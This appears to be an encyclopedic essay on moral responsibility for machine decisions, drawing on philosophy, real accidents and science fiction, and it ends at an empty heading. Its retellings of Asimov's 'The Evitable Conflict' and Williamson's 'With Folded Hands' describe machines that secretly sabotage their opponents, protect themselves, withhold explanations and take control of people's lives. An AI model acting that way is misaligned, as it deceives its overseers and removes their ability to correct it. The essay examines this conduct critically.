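# Moral responsibility and complicity when people delegate consequential decisions to machines

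## Delegating a decision and answering for its result

Moral responsibility for machine decisions, a subject in ethics, law and the philosophy of technology, concerns who should answer for the harm when a person or an institution has let a machine make a consequential decision, such as who receives a benefit payment, who stays in prison or what a missile hits. A person is morally responsible for an outcome when their relation to it makes it fitting to praise them, blame them or ask for their reasons. It is often hard to find anyone with that relation to a machine's decision. Nobody may have chosen the harmful outcome, although many people chose to build, buy, approve or use the system that produced it. The question of complicity is whether those people share the blame.

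The worry is older than present-day AI. A slide in a 1979 IBM presentation warned that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze recalls the slide in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), and notes that automated systems have since been used to screen job applications, direct police patrols, allocate health care and estimate pupils' grades.

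### Tools, advice and delegation

Delegating a decision means letting another agent or a machine settle a question that one had the authority to settle oneself. The person who hands the question over is the delegator. Delegation differs from using a tool and from taking advice. Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. If she looks at a live rain map on her phone and works out for herself that the clouds are coming her way, she is using the phone as a tool. If she reads a forecast that gives a 40 per cent chance of rain, and weighs it against the look of the sky and the weight of her bag, she is taking advice, which she can follow or ignore. If she adopts a rule of taking the umbrella when the forecast is above 30 per cent and leaving it at home otherwise, she is delegating, because the forecast now settles the question.

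The umbrella rule comes from *AI as Mediator* (2021) by Bob Williamson, a professor of machine learning. He argues that the delegator remains responsible when she gets wet, because she chose the rule and its risk, and that blaming the phone would be absurd. He says the same of graver decisions, because the chain always leads back to a person who commissioned the system, and that person is responsible. He also sees a moral advantage in delegation, since people can check an explicit rule against its record but can hardly do that with a daily hunch.

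But the umbrella example favors this conclusion because the woman knows the size of the risk and bears it herself. A bank that lets a program refuse loans puts the loss on somebody else, and may have little idea how often the program errs, or why. The line between advice and delegation is also less firm in an office than it is in theory. A loan officer who receives recommendations and approves every one of them has formally kept the decision, but in practice the program makes it. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is common and is known as automation bias.

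How much of a decision people hand over also matters. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, separates original decisions, which set a rule, from derivative decisions, which apply it. For example, a triage nurse might follow hospital guidelines and place a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh argues, the people who wrote them are responsible, provided that the nurse applied them correctly and in a legitimate role. On this view, computers may make derivative decisions but should never make original ones. This division is workable for a program that follows written rules, but much harder to apply to a system that derives its own rule from data.

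### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the control condition requires that the person had an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting, and the knowledge condition requires that she was aware of what she was doing. In the entry's example of the knowledge condition, John presses a button on a wall that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, or did not know Mary was there, he does not seem blameworthy.

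Philosophers disagree about what John must have known to be responsible for Mary's broken arm. The disputed requirements are that he knew what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow from it, and that he had an alternative. On consequences, some hold that he must have believed Mary might break her arm, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. For many, it is enough that a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm.

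Ignorance does not always excuse. If John walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill", his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers would blame him for the fall as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock is still engaged. She is to blame if she is to blame for not knowing. Loss of control does not always excuse either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that a drunk man may have lost control of himself, but his responsibility traces back to his free choice to get drunk. A few philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, hold that blame must always trace back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. If they are right, many ordinary wrongdoers may be blameless, and so may an official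 who never thought to ask how a program worked.

A learning system weakens both control and knowledge, the two conditions for responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems as under-specified, because machine learning lets them reach a goal without explicit instructions for reaching it. Their behaviour is therefore less certain than that of ordinary software. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) had earlier distinguished three ways in which a machine can be independent of people. It can run without their direct intervention, without their continuous oversight and without their explicit instruction. The first two chiefly reduce people's control, and the third chiefly their knowledge.

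One of her imagined accidents shows the effect on each person involved. David manages a good care home and has brought in robots that help elderly residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and the robots adapt their pressure and speed to each user. A resident named Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running in the garden. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

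David controlled whether the home used the robots, but not this lift. The engineers chose how the machine would learn, but it kept adapting after it left them. Nobody expected the combination of an odd request and a lawnmower, but anybody could have expected that a lifting machine would some day hurt someone. The dispute about John's knowledge therefore has a practical effect here. David and the engineers meet the knowledge condition if a general expectation of injury is enough, but not if they had to foresee something close to this failure.

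People who only read a system's output can be just as badly placed to answer for the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) discusses American judges who consulted a program's risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how it calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret. Some authors infer that such systems create a responsibility gap, where blame for a harm seems appropriate but no one is a fitting target for it.

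### One accident, several kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible for Tom's injury?" can mean at least four things, one of which is what caused it. Porter and colleagues, who adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By that test, the robot, the lawnmower, Tom's choice of words and David's decision to bring in the machines were all causally responsible, so causal responsibility does not single out anyone for blame.

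Tom may instead want reasons. David is answerable for choosing the robots, and the developers for the range of their tests, because each can rightly be asked for reasons. Goetze uses a refused loan to show what a person loses when no one is answerable. An applicant can ask a human adviser to explain, dispute the explanation and complain to a supervisor, whereas a program can respond only to the inputs its designers provided for. A person can owe an answer without being guilty. In the Blog of the APA, Goetze compares developers and users to the parents of a child who has done damage. We expect the parents to explain, apologise and put things right even if they did not control or foresee what the child did.

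Blame requires more, normally some fault. Porter sets a fairly low threshold for it. She attributes the harm to the people who took part in the decision to delegate, even though their control and knowledge later lapsed. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, or if their purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others. David wanted to help residents and spare his staff exhausting work, and the developers seem to have been careful, so quite possibly nobody in this story deserves blame.

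Liability means having to compensate someone or suffer punishment, whether or not one is morally at fault, so an inquiry can find someone liable to compensate Tom without finding a culprit. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s that software developers should be strictly liable for their products, as makers of hazardous materials can be even when they have done nothing wrong. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a party can even bear vicarious responsibility without having contributed to the cause.

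### Why the machine is not usually a candidate for blame

A moral agent is a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them, and can therefore be blamed. Most philosophers deny that present machines qualify, but for different reasons. Porter and colleagues say that a machine cannot choose to do otherwise. Carissa Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they lack sentience, and Robert Sparrow objects that a thing that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Alrawashdeh thinks that a computer could at best have superficial knowledge that torture is wrong, since it has never been in pain.

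Some philosophers think a machine could be a moral agent. Daniel Dennett argued in 1997 that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires, like HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could bear moral responsibility. John Sullins would grant full moral agency to a robot that did a nurse's work independently and understood its duties. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders take a middle position. They compare artificial agents to dogs, which can be the source of good and bad actions and which people correct without holding them responsible. They propose modifying or deleting programs that behave badly. Deborah Johnson objects that this turns attention away from the humans who design and deploy those programs. Much of the disagreement is about whether moral understanding requires feeling and free choice or only the right sort of behaviour, so greater skill in machines will not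 settle it alone.

The law treats companies as persons, and the prevailing view in philosophy, which Porter and colleagues follow, is that institutions, like people, are moral agents. People can therefore blame a care company in a way they cannot blame its robot.

### Complicity and the people around the machine

A person is complicit in a wrong when they share the blame for it because they contributed to it, without being its main author. Someone who knowingly lends a burglar a ladder is complicit in the burglary. Philosophers disagree about how much an accomplice must contribute and know, and about whether a person can be an accomplice when the main act is done by a machine.

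People in six roles could come under suspicion if, for example, Tom's robot had a fault that some people knew about. One person set the aim by deciding that machines should lift the residents and what this might cost. The builder designed and tested the robot, and a supplier sold it or provided a part or the data. The approver signed it off as fit for use. The operator switched it on that morning. The bystander had no part in running the machine but could have spoken up, perhaps as a colleague who had seen a rough lift the week before. One person can hold several roles, as David does if he wanted the robots and also approved them.

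The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for a harm to which many people each contributed a little. The accidents involving the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, are an example. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports, and they thought it hard to blame any single person. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she tended to ignore them.

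When people rely on a machine, bystanders can affect the outcome as much as operators. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with the automated Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because they assumed its crew had information from Aegis that they lacked.

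### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, officials and lawyers call an automated decision process a "loop" when they describe a person's role in it. With a human in the loop, the system's decision takes effect only after a person approves it. For example, a clerk signs each loan refusal. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, like a clerk who watches the refusals go out and can stop them. With the human out of the loop, the refusals go out without review. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, drew the same distinctions for weapons, based on whether a robot fires only on human command, fires under an operator who can override it, or selects and attacks targets without any human input.

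Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are less exact than they sound. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the traffic ahead. The same driver, doing the same things, is in the loop if the process is defined to include steering and the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. Jason DiNapoli, a lawyer in the United States Army, has a more serious objection, which is that the labels set no threshold for how real the person's involvement must be. He would prefer a standard of meaningful human control.

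Another of Porter's scenarios supports his point. A self-driving car detects a child in the road late and prompts its passenger, Jacinta, to take over. She has too little time to respond, and the car hits and injures the child. An official chart could place Jacinta on the loop, but she could not have prevented the collision.

### Four questions for every case

Labels and job titles are therefore a poor guide to responsibility, and it is better to ask the same four questions about each case. Who set the aim? A machine may select the means, but somebody usually wanted the result it was meant to produce, or accepted the risk of a worse one. Who could have known, including people who would have known if they had asked? Who had enough time, understanding and authority to stop it? Who was blamed after the harm? That person may not be an answer to any of the first three questions.

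The answers are incomplete in Tom's case. The care home set the aim, and its manager and the developers could have known of a general danger but could hardly have foreseen this one. No one in Porter's scenario had time to stop the lift, and the scenario ends with Tom in severe pain, before anyone starts looking for a culprit.

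## Stories of societies run by machines: Forster, Williamson and Asimov

Tom's care home gave a robot one task, and the robot did it badly. Fiction writers can imagine machines running a whole society, and doing it well. E. M. Forster (1909), Jack Williamson (1947) and Isaac Asimov (1950) each wrote a story about a society run by machines. Forster's machine eventually breaks down, Williamson's robots do exactly what they promise, and Asimov's computers keep the peace but sacrifice a few careers. Readers can use these stories to ask whether delegation can be wrong even when nothing malfunctions, though the stories are not evidence of how real machines behave.

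### A machine that nobody understands

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagines people who live underground, one to a room, and depend on a worldwide Machine for air, food, medicine, music and conversation. The Machine also assigns rooms and can refuse a request for euthanasia, and a Central Committee decides who may become a father. Every infant is examined at birth, and those who seem likely to grow too strong are killed.

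Nobody alive in Forster's "The Machine Stops" agreed to live under the Machine. Vashti, who lectures on music, was born into it and consents only in the sense that she has never wanted anything else. Her son Kuno wants to walk on the surface of the earth. He climbs out through an old ventilation shaft without a permit, and the Mending Apparatus, a repair system with long white worm-like arms, drags him back. A woman who comes to help him dies when one of the arms pierces her throat. The Committee then threatens Kuno with Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface, where the air is deadly.

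Since a committee exists, people could in principle take their decisions back. But the engineers who understood the whole Machine are long dead, and each of their successors understands only part of the instructions they left. The Central Committee announces changes, such as the abolition of respirators, but doesn't really cause them. When gasping noises begin to spoil the music, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. She threatens to take her complaint to the Central Committee, but it accepts no personal complaints, so she must complain through the committee she is complaining about. After a while people get used to the noises, the stinking bath water and the mouldy artificial fruit.

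When the beds stop appearing in Forster's "The Machine Stops", people cannot get used to going without sleep. They decide that someone must be meddling with the Machine and demand that he be made Homeless, although there is no such person. The committee finally admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and a famous lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently out of sympathy for the Machine. The air and the light fail, and the population dies in the tunnels.

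Vashti could not have repaired anything, but she laughed when Kuno told her that the Machine was stopping. If ignorance excuses people only when it is not their own fault, hers is a poor excuse. The lecturer's is worse, because he had taught his audiences to avoid direct observation and prefer ideas at tenth hand. Forster is gentler with them. At the end, mother and son weep for humanity and not for themselves, and he compares mankind to a man strangled by clothes he wove himself. Nearly everyone in the story helped cause the disaster and suffers from it, which makes it a problem of many hands across a whole civilisation.

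### Help that nobody can refuse

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), nothing breaks down. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. Walking home one day, he finds a new showroom of small black robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The humanoid that greets him knows his name. It offers his wife a free trial and tells him it is time to discuss liquidating his business. Its brochure shows a woman toiling at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, and then enjoying herself while humanoids do the work.

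The customers in *With Folded Hands* do consent, at least at first, and the offer is good. The humanoid robots charge nothing, and they soon replace police officers and bank tellers and put Underhill out of business. Each household accepts a service, but nobody votes on the combined result. Once the humanoids run everything, they forbid any activity that might hurt someone, and they count unhappiness as a harm. They give drugs or brain surgery to people who stay unhappy.

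Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, invented the humanoids. According to Schlock Value's review of *With Folded Hands* (2021), his discovery of a new physical force had set off a war that devastated his home planet, and he built the humanoids so that people could never fight such a war again. Because he distrusted human beings, he made sure that no one, including himself, could interfere with the machines. He and Underhill try to destroy their control centre from a distance and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up contented, with no memory of having made them. Underhill, afraid of the same operation, assures them that he is happy, and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

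Sledge gave the machines an unlimited order to guard people from harm, and he was better placed than anyone to foresee what they might do with it. He meant well, though. Jack Williamson wrote the story after the atomic bombings of Japan, and azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch* quotes his fear that well-intended inventions might prove disastrous in the long run. The householders are harder to blame, since each wanted only an end to drudgery. Underhill was alarmed from the first afternoon, but he worried mainly about his sales.

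Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a general warning about such cases in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that a machine may act too quickly and irrevocably for its users to intervene, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. He also imagined a machine that plans a war by rules for scoring victory. If the rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may achieve victory under the rules while sacrificing the country. Sledge made this kind of mistake, because he wanted to prevent another war but ordered his machines to prevent all harm.

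### Small errors in a planned economy

Wiener's warning applies less clearly to Asimov's story, because Asimov's machines may be doing just what their makers wanted. "The Evitable Conflict" is the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a collection about robots bound by the First Law of Robotics, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In this story, four giant calculating Machines, one for each region of the earth, direct the world economy under the same law. War, famine and unemployment have ended. Property owners follow the Machines' directions without being forced, because doing so is the wisest course.

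In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, has noticed small errors in the world economy, which the Machines run. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almadén are short of their target and a food plant at Tientsin is laying off workers. The Machines are not supposed to err, and Byerley fears that war will return if they fail. The research director of the company that built them tells him that no human can check them, because mathematicians designed an artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and continued like this for ten steps. Byerley has the steel figures put to the Machine itself, and it replies only that "the matter admits of no explanation".

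Byerley then visits the regions. In Shanghai the regional head, Ching, calls his job a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. He says waste is below a tenth of one per cent of output, although Byerley reminds him that it was once about a hundred times lower. Ching also mentions the curious case of Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant. The Machine allowed a more efficient competitor to open in the same city and did not warn Vrasayana to modernise or merge. He lost the plant and took a job with the competitor, with less responsibility and lower pay. Lincoln Ngoma, who heads the Tropic Region, regards the Machine as a convenience that people could do without if they had to, though perhaps less well and less quickly. So the officials either do not mind having lost control or believe they could easily recover it, and none of them tries to recover it.

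Byerley finds that people connected with the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines. Deseret News' *Isaac Asimov on AI and robots* (2026) observes that Byerley cannot imagine the Machines acting against political opponents. He concludes that the members have been disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them. The crowd in Forster's story made much the same guess when the beds failed. Byerley wants to outlaw the Society and require everyone in an executive or technical post to swear an oath against it.

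Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Sabotage by disobedient executives could not have caused them, because a Machine treats disobedience as more data and adjusts its next instruction to allow for it. The Machines, she reasons, have widened the First Law from protecting each human being to protecting humanity. Humanity now depends on them, so they must first protect themselves, and they are easing their enemies out of positions where those people could do damage. They do this with as little harm as possible. Vrasayana can still earn a living, the engineer in charge of the Mexican Canal has merely lost an important project, and the directors of World Steel are losing their grip on the industry. The Machine will not explain this, because the truth would make people unhappy.

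Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war, and that now at least the Machines understand those forces. Asimov Reviews describes Byerley as "vaguely disturbed" by her answer, but that is too mild, because he calls the prospect horrible. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, since people can now avoid every conflict and only the Machines are inevitable.

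Calvin and Byerley both hold uncomfortable positions. A drought can ruin a man, but not because of his opinions, so Calvin's comparison with the climate misses what is peculiar about Vrasayana's case. Byerley had just proposed removing the same people from the same posts by law, which would have restricted civil liberties somewhat, and the Machines did it more kindly. If he still has a complaint, it must be that they acted in secret or that the decision was not theirs to make.

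### Whether a better decision is enough

Calvin's side of the dispute relies on an argument from better performance. If a machine decides some class of questions better than any available person, with fewer errors and less prejudice, then keeping the decision in human hands means accepting avoidable mistakes. Those mistakes harm patients, defendants and workers, who presumably care most about getting the right result. So delegation is permissible, and refusing to delegate may even be wrong. The philosopher Christine Susienka rejects this conclusion in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), but acknowledges the appeal of the idea that human fallibility might oblige us to hand some decisions over. By Calvin's reasoning, Vrasayana has little to complain of, since his demotion is a very small harm compared with a return of war and famine.

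But what counts as better depends on a standard of success that somebody has to choose. In Susienka's example, a bank may care more about avoiding bad loans than about judging every applicant correctly, and so accept a credit program that rejects many people who would have repaid. A good record by that standard cannot show that it was the right standard to choose.

The Society for Humanity disputes the standard too. It wants to take power back from the Machines, presumably even if the economy then runs less smoothly. A Machine that enters Vrasayana's loss in its accounts as a small drop in income has already decided the political question against him. A defender of the Machines could reply that they should count self-government as a benefit and weigh it with the rest. That is reasonable, but someone must then decide how much self-government is worth, and a machine's good record at producing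 steel does not qualify it to answer. (Asimov later let a computer take over elections as well, in "Franchise".)

Whether Wiener's warning applies here depends on what the builders wanted. They wrote a law that protected each human being, but if Calvin is right, the Machines act on one that protects humanity and allows slight harm to individuals. If the builders would have rejected this wider law, the Machines are pursuing an imitation of the purpose they wanted, and they learned of it only through anomalies in the steel figures. If they would have welcomed it, the warning gives no ground for objecting to what happened to Vrasayana. Wiener was concerned with machines that pursue the wrong purpose, and said less about whether people may hand the right purpose over to a machine.

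Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to perform some tasks, whether or not they can. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book was answering, among others, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because a computer has not lived a human life. However much it knows, he argued, we should not give it tasks that demand wisdom or put it in place of a person where respect, understanding and love matter.

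Under Weizenbaum's rule, people would decide whether Vrasayana's opinions make him too dangerous to run a factory. In the story, people gave the Machines only production planning, and the Machines went from there to deciding how to treat their opponents. A government applying the rule beforehand would probably have approved the planning of iodine and steel, since production plans are a natural thing to compute. The rule protects people like Vrasayana only if somebody keeps checking what the machine has come to decide.

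### The duty to decide in person

Susienka responds to an objection to Weizenbaum's claim, that nothing is lost by using a machine whose decisions are as good as a judge's. She grants, for the sake of argument, that the machine always reaches the conclusion that human experts would reach, but objects that nobody then bears the moral weight of the decision. She argues that a person who receives a life sentence, or whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life, endorses it and communicates it. She connects this with what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. An official who passes on a program's output does not show this respect, even when the output is correct.

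Her argument covers judges and doctors, who already have duties to the particular people before them, and citizens, who have duties to one another. She sets aside weapons and self-driving cars, where a person often has no time to take back control. She also thinks that delegation harms those who delegate, because people who stop making hard judgements lose some of their ability to make them. Applying a punishment case by case forces a judge to ask whether it is just at all. Citizens who leave such matters to a program may stop thinking of their laws as their own responsibility.

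Susienka argues less convincingly that a program judges people by the record of others who resemble them, when each deserves a judgement about their own case. Doctors and insurers also rely on averages, and a doctor who ignored survival rates would hardly be showing patients respect. Her better point is that somebody must still decide to apply the average to a particular patient and answer for that decision.

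Susienka doubts that having a person sign off the machine's decisions would be enough. The supervisor would be under pressure to agree, and would rarely overrule the system unless the incentives changed in ways that made it less efficient. She concedes that someone whom prejudiced courts have treated badly may prefer an artificial judge, and she would not necessarily stop them from having one. She also accepts that a society may decide a machine is the best option available, but thinks it should admit that it is giving something up. She leaves the exact limits to public debate and thinks liberty, health and personal relationships are the areas most likely to be protected.

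In her terms, Vrasayana's complaint is that no one judged his case or even told him there was one. Ching, whose office made him responsible for the region's welfare, says of the old iodine plant that they "left it all to the Machine". Vrasayana was wronged even if Calvin is right about the danger of war. The public was wronged too, because the Society's members were among the few people still asking whether the arrangement was a good one.

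Still, Byerley's oath, a human decision, would have left the same people worse off. Susienka could answer that they might have fought an oath in court or at an election, which nobody can do when the penalty looks like ordinary business competition. That seems right, but some of them might still have preferred the quiet demotion, so respect can hardly be the only thing that matters to them.

### When a responsibility gap is a relief

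Being responsible for a decision also hurts the person who makes it. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that this is sometimes a good reason to let a machine decide and to accept that nobody is responsible afterwards. He welcomes some of these responsibility gaps, which most philosophers treat as defects, but only where the choice is tragic, meaning that two moral obligations conflict and any decision must sacrifice one of them. For example, if a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one, her duty to the other does not disappear. Danaher takes the point from Bernard Williams, who compared moral conflicts with conflicts between desires. A man who spends the summer in Aruba may enjoy it and still regret not having gone to New York.

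Danaher describes three ways of coping with such choices. People can deny that anything was sacrificed, which is comfortable but dishonest. They can take responsibility themselves, which builds character but exposes them to guilt and to unfair blame from those who would have chosen differently. Or they can delegate the choice, though delegating to other people often just moves the distress to them. For example, social media companies employ moderators to view violent and abusive material so that the rest of us don't have to, and the moderators suffer for it. Danaher assumes that present machines feel no distress, so delegating to them causes less of it overall. But that benefit is lost if people then look for someone to blame, so he thinks they should accept the gap in responsibility.

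The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees, arguing that hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is agonising. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to share a field may sensibly go to an arbitrator, and they need not answer for the line he draws. Danaher adds that where a choice really is tragic, nobody deserved blame for it in the first place. The farmers' case is a doubtful precedent, however, because responsibility passes to an arbitrator who can explain his line and answer for it, and Danaher needs a case in which responsibility disappears.

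Danaher also considers whether drawing lots would serve as well. He says it might when the claims are equal, but not when a health service must weigh hundreds of considerations to divide its funds. Another objection is that algorithms make tragic choices more painful, because programmers have to spell out trade-offs that a human judge can fudge. For example, risk scores for defendants cannot satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose which to give up. Danaher concedes that this can happen, but he points out that designers can also build systems that do not reveal how they weigh the considerations, and he thinks this is sometimes preferable in tragic cases. This is where he and Susienka disagree most. She sees the discomfort of deciding as part of taking another person seriously, while he sees it as a burden that we should reduce if we can. His view is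 most attractive from the doctor's perspective, but the patient she does not save, or his family, will probably want to know why.

What happened to Vrasayana looks like the kind of tragic choice that Danaher would let people delegate, with a few careers on one side and the danger of war on the other. Calvin also enjoys the relief Danaher describes, since nobody has to feel guilty about the choice. But Danaher says that people should delegate only to a system they have reason to trust, after openly discussing whether the choice is truly tragic. He adds that they might use social insurance to compensate those whom the system unexpectedly harms. Nobody discussed whether the Machines should deal with their opponents, because nobody knew that they were doing it. Vrasayana cannot claim compensation for an injury that he takes for bad luck in business. People also had reason to distrust the Machines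 with this decision, because the Machines were removing people who wanted to get rid of them. Byerley has even less claim to relief from guilt than Calvin, because he is still World Co-ordinator and she has now told him what is happening and to whom.

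## Stories of people who carry out a machine's verdict: Asimov, Dickson and Lalami

Asimov's Machines ruined Vrasayana through ordinary business competition, so nobody had to bring him the verdict. More often, people have to deliver a machine's decision. They send the demand, make the arrest or lock the door, and can usually say truthfully that the decision was not theirs. Such people appear in Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), where one citizen stands in for a whole electorate, and in Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), where a quarrel with a book club leads to a death sentence. They also appear in Laila Lalami's novel *The Dream Hotel* (2025), where a woman is kept in detention because of a risk score.

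### The only voter in America

Asimov set "Franchise" in November 2008. A computer called Multivac, half a mile long and three storeys high, decides American elections after questioning the one citizen it has selected as most representative. This year it has selected Norman Muller, a shop clerk from Indiana. His father-in-law, who is old enough to remember voting, explains that as computers got better at predicting results from early returns, they needed fewer votes, until Multivac needed only one, and nobody ever had to propose abolishing elections. In reality, CBS had used a computer, UNIVAC, to forecast the 1952 presidential election.

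Muller never names a candidate. He answers questions for three hours, and Theory and Practice's *‘Franchise’ (1955) by Isaac Asimov* (2025) lists the price of eggs, how often he mows the lawn and his favourite colour among the subjects. Meanwhile, instruments record his bodily reactions, and Multivac uses these to calculate how strongly he feels. Multivac already has most of the information it needs, but according to Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), it needs Muller because it cannot measure certain social influences by itself.

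Muller contributes information, as a thermometer does to a weather forecast. An ordinary voter has almost no influence on who wins, but she makes a choice and can give her reasons for it. Muller's answers may settle the presidency, yet he makes no choice and has no idea how his opinion about eggs affects the result. He therefore lacks both the control and the knowledge that moral responsibility normally requires.

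Choosing Muller to represent the country gives the other citizens no say, whether or not he is typical of them. If he is, another typical citizen would have produced much the same result, so it hardly matters that Muller was chosen. If he isn't, the country gets its president because of one clerk's mood on election day.

Apart from the information, Muller mainly supplies a name, so officials can call the result a citizen's vote and the public can blame him if the new president governs badly. He seems to sense this. "The responsibility is too great," he tells his wife on the eve of the election. The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* compares him with today's undecided voters and describes him as feeling strongly about almost nothing. That may be a little hard on him. His fear is reasonable, because he is about to become what later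 writers call a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails.

By the end Muller is proud of himself, and Asimov writes that the citizens have exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise" through him. Muller hardly seems complicit in anything. The officials who prepare him for the interview are more plausible accomplices, since they know how little it resembles voting.

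### A debt of $4.98

The machines in Dickson's *Computers Don't Argue* (1965) sort punch cards and are much less impressive than Multivac. The story consists entirely of letters, cards, memos and police messages. It begins when Walter Child, of Panduk, Michigan, pays the Treasure Book Club for a copy of Kipling's *Kim* and receives one with half the pages missing. He sends it back and asks for a whole copy or a refund. The club sends him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped* instead and bills him $4.98 for it. He returns that too, but the bills keep coming.

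Samuel Grimes, the club's collection manager, is the first person who could end the matter. Child has already written to the club twice to explain, so Grimes could look up the letters and cancel the debt. Instead, he sends a form letter threatening to turn the account over to a collection agency. When Child asks for a direct answer from a human being, Grimes turns the account over. The agency, which knows only the amount, adds interest and charges, demands payment twice and refers the case to its attorneys.

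The attorney, Hagthorpe Pruitt, knows more, because Child, delighted to have reached a human being at last, writes him a full account of both books. Pruitt replies that he has no information about any returned book, and that the club would hardly have hired him if Child's story were true. He treats the club's claim as evidence that the claim is true. He could have telephoned the club to check, but he goes to court and wins a judgment for $15.66, including costs.

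The Chicago court sends a punch card to Panduk so that the debt can be collected where Child lives. A clerk named Joe mistakes the sum on the card for the number of a criminal statute, 1566, and forwards the card to his colleague Harry in the criminal section. Joe's own note mentions that the card came from a minor claims court, which does not try serious crimes, so he could have spotted the mistake. But the card appeared to belong to another department, and sending it there was correct procedure. Harry's computer then lists a convicted kidnapper called A. Walter, and the police are soon looking for a man they believe abducted a child named Robert Louis Stevenson.

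By this time Child has gone to Chicago to confront Grimes, and officers arrest him at the book club. They report that he was using the alias Walter Anthony Child and trying to collect $4.98 from an employee. That is nearly the whole truth of the case, but they treat it as a detail of the arrest. Grimes knows who his visitor is, but nothing in the file suggests that he told the officers.

No trial has taken place, so there is no transcript, but the records computer lists one as apparently misfiled. Judge McDivot, who has to pass sentence, sensibly asks his friend Tony Malagasi in the records division whether the victim was harmed. Malagasi queries a search unit, which queries the national statistics office about Robert Louis Stevenson. The office correctly replies that he is dead and that he died at 44, and offers further information, which the search unit declines. Stevenson died in 1894,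 and Child would have been freed if anyone had asked for the year.

Malagasi does notice that there is strangely little background on the killer or the victim, and the name Stevenson reminds him of pirates and buried loot. He guesses that this was a gangland murder and passes the guess to the judge, adding that he does not want to be quoted.

None of these people wishes Child any harm, and few of them say anything false. But each could have discovered the mistake by asking one more question, so their ignorance is a weak excuse. It is weaker for Pruitt, who had the whole story in Child's own words, than for the agency, which had only a number. Malagasi had doubts but decided to trust the record.

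### The judge, the warden and the governor

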